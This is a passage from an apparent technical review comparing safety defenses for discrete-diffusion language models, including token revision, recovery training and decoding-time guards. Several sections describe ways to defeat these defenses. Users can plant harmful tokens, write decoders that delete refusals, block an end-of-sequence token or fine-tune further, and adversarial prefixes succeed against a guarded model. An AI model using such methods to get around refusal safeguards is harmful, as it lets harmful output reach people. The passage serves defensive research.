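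DiffusionGemma starts from up to 256 random tokens instead of blanks, keeps its confident predictions at each step and replaces the rest with new random tokens, according to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026). It is adapted from Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 (*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, 2026). *The Tokens Strike Back* lists it among the models in which any token can change at any step.

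Yao's own method, Token-to-Mask refinement, blanks a doubtful token instead of replacing it immediately. After each step, it blanks earlier tokens whose current probability is below 0.7, and the model fills the gaps later with better context. It can blank a given position at most three times, and at most half of the eligible tokens in one step. Yao illustrates the difference with a hand-written sentence about medicine that contains "eat" where it needs "take". LLaDA2.1-mini gave "eat" a probability of 0.41 and "take" 0.25. LLaDA2.1's own rule keeps "eat" because it is still the most probable token, while Token-to-Mask blanks it because 0.41 is below 0.7.

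With this method, the 16-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1-mini scored higher on 15 of 17 benchmarks, including a rise from 89.6% to 91.2% on GSM8K, but it needed 2.0 to 3.1 times as many passes through the network. Dream and the base version of LLaDA did not improve. Neither had been trained to make corrections, and LLaDA's training loss covers only the blanks, so its predictions for words that are already visible are probably unreliable.

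### Whether revision helps recovery

With revision, harmful words no longer have to stay in the response. But these rules remove words that fit their context badly, and a harmful word fits well among other harmful words. A stray "Sure" in a response that otherwise reads as a refusal should have low probability, so the model should drop it, but the same rule should also drop "sorry" from a response that otherwise reads as a harmful answer. Revision for quality therefore tends to push a response toward whichever kind of text, harmful or safe, already makes up most of it.

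Recovery training might shift that balance. RA and A2D train a model to fill blanks with something safe even when the surrounding words are harmful. If this carried over to the predictions for visible words, a revising model would give harmful words a low probability and remove them. Each removal would then make the remaining harmful words easier to remove. This is a conjecture, and there don't seem to be any published safety tests of LLaDA2.1's editing or of Token-to-Mask.

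The closest evidence comes from *The Tokens Strike Back*, which also tested SADDER on UDLM and Duo, two models in which every token can change. With SADDER, unsafe continuations of toxic text fell from 68.5% to 45.9% in UDLM. In Duo, generating eight continuations and choosing the safest worked better than SADDER but took eight times the compute. These tests measured how the models continued toxic text, so they provide little evidence about returning to a refusal.

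Revision also removes a safeguard of standard decoding, where a committed refusal stays in the response. Singh's attack works by removing that refusal, and a decoder that revises text can remove a refusal by accident. DiffuGuard's repair is especially risky because it bans the removed words from their old positions, so if it wrongly flags a refusal as harmful, it can't put "sorry" back where it was.

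Both reruns of DiffuGuard show signs of this. In *The Tokens Strike Back*, Dream refused 99.5% of the plainly harmful requests in XSTest without the defense and 75.8% with it, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 55.5% to 64.1%. In the steering paper's tests, an adversarial prefix never succeeded against Dream without the defense but succeeded 35.4% of the time with it. The added randomness may have contributed. The reruns may also have triggered repairs more often than Li and colleagues' original tests, which found no significant harm on 500 harmless requests. A decoder could reduce the risk by classifying the response before and after each repair and keeping the safer version.

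### Who can apply training and decoding methods

If a developer trains a model to recover and releases it, everyone who downloads it gets the protection, whereas a decoding method protects only the people whose software uses it. But an operator can add a decoding method to an existing model without training the model, and can adjust or remove the method if it causes problems.

The difference matters most when users run the model themselves, because they can leave out DiffuGuard or SADDER. They can also write a decoder that deletes refusals. Of the two approaches, only recovery training gives an open model any protection against its own user. It still works if the user plants harmful words and then decodes normally, but it doesn't stop a user who blocks A2D's end-of-sequence token or trains the model further.

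A company that hosts a model can prevent users from placing text in the response. The main risk is then a prompt that gets the model to write harmful words itself, and early commitment or steering may help more against such prompts than DiffuGuard's repair. If the company offers gap-filling, it needs protection against planted text. Recovery training has an advantage there because it leaves the user's own words alone.

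DiffuGuard's repair and RA could work well together. The repair leaves about 13 tokens of a harmful answer in a 128-token response. With 8 to 16 harmful tokens already in the response, LLaDA gave harmful responses 69–89% of the time before RA and 3–8% after it. A repair could therefore cut the harmful text in a badly contaminated response to an amount from which an RA model usually recovers. However, those rates come from models that had over 100 steps left, and a repair allows only eight.

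Some decoding methods would need changes to work with fine-tuned models. Early commitment looks for words like "sorry", so it would rarely act on an A2D model, which refuses by ending the response. Steering vectors from the original model might not suit a fine-tuned one, because training changes the network's internal states.

The main tests of all four decoding methods used models without recovery training. Li and colleagues leave combining decoding methods with recovery training to future work, and suggest using the attacks that DiffuGuard detects as new training examples. A more direct experiment would be to run the original LLaDA and an RA version on the same requests, with and without the repair, and check the responses for coherence as well as harm.
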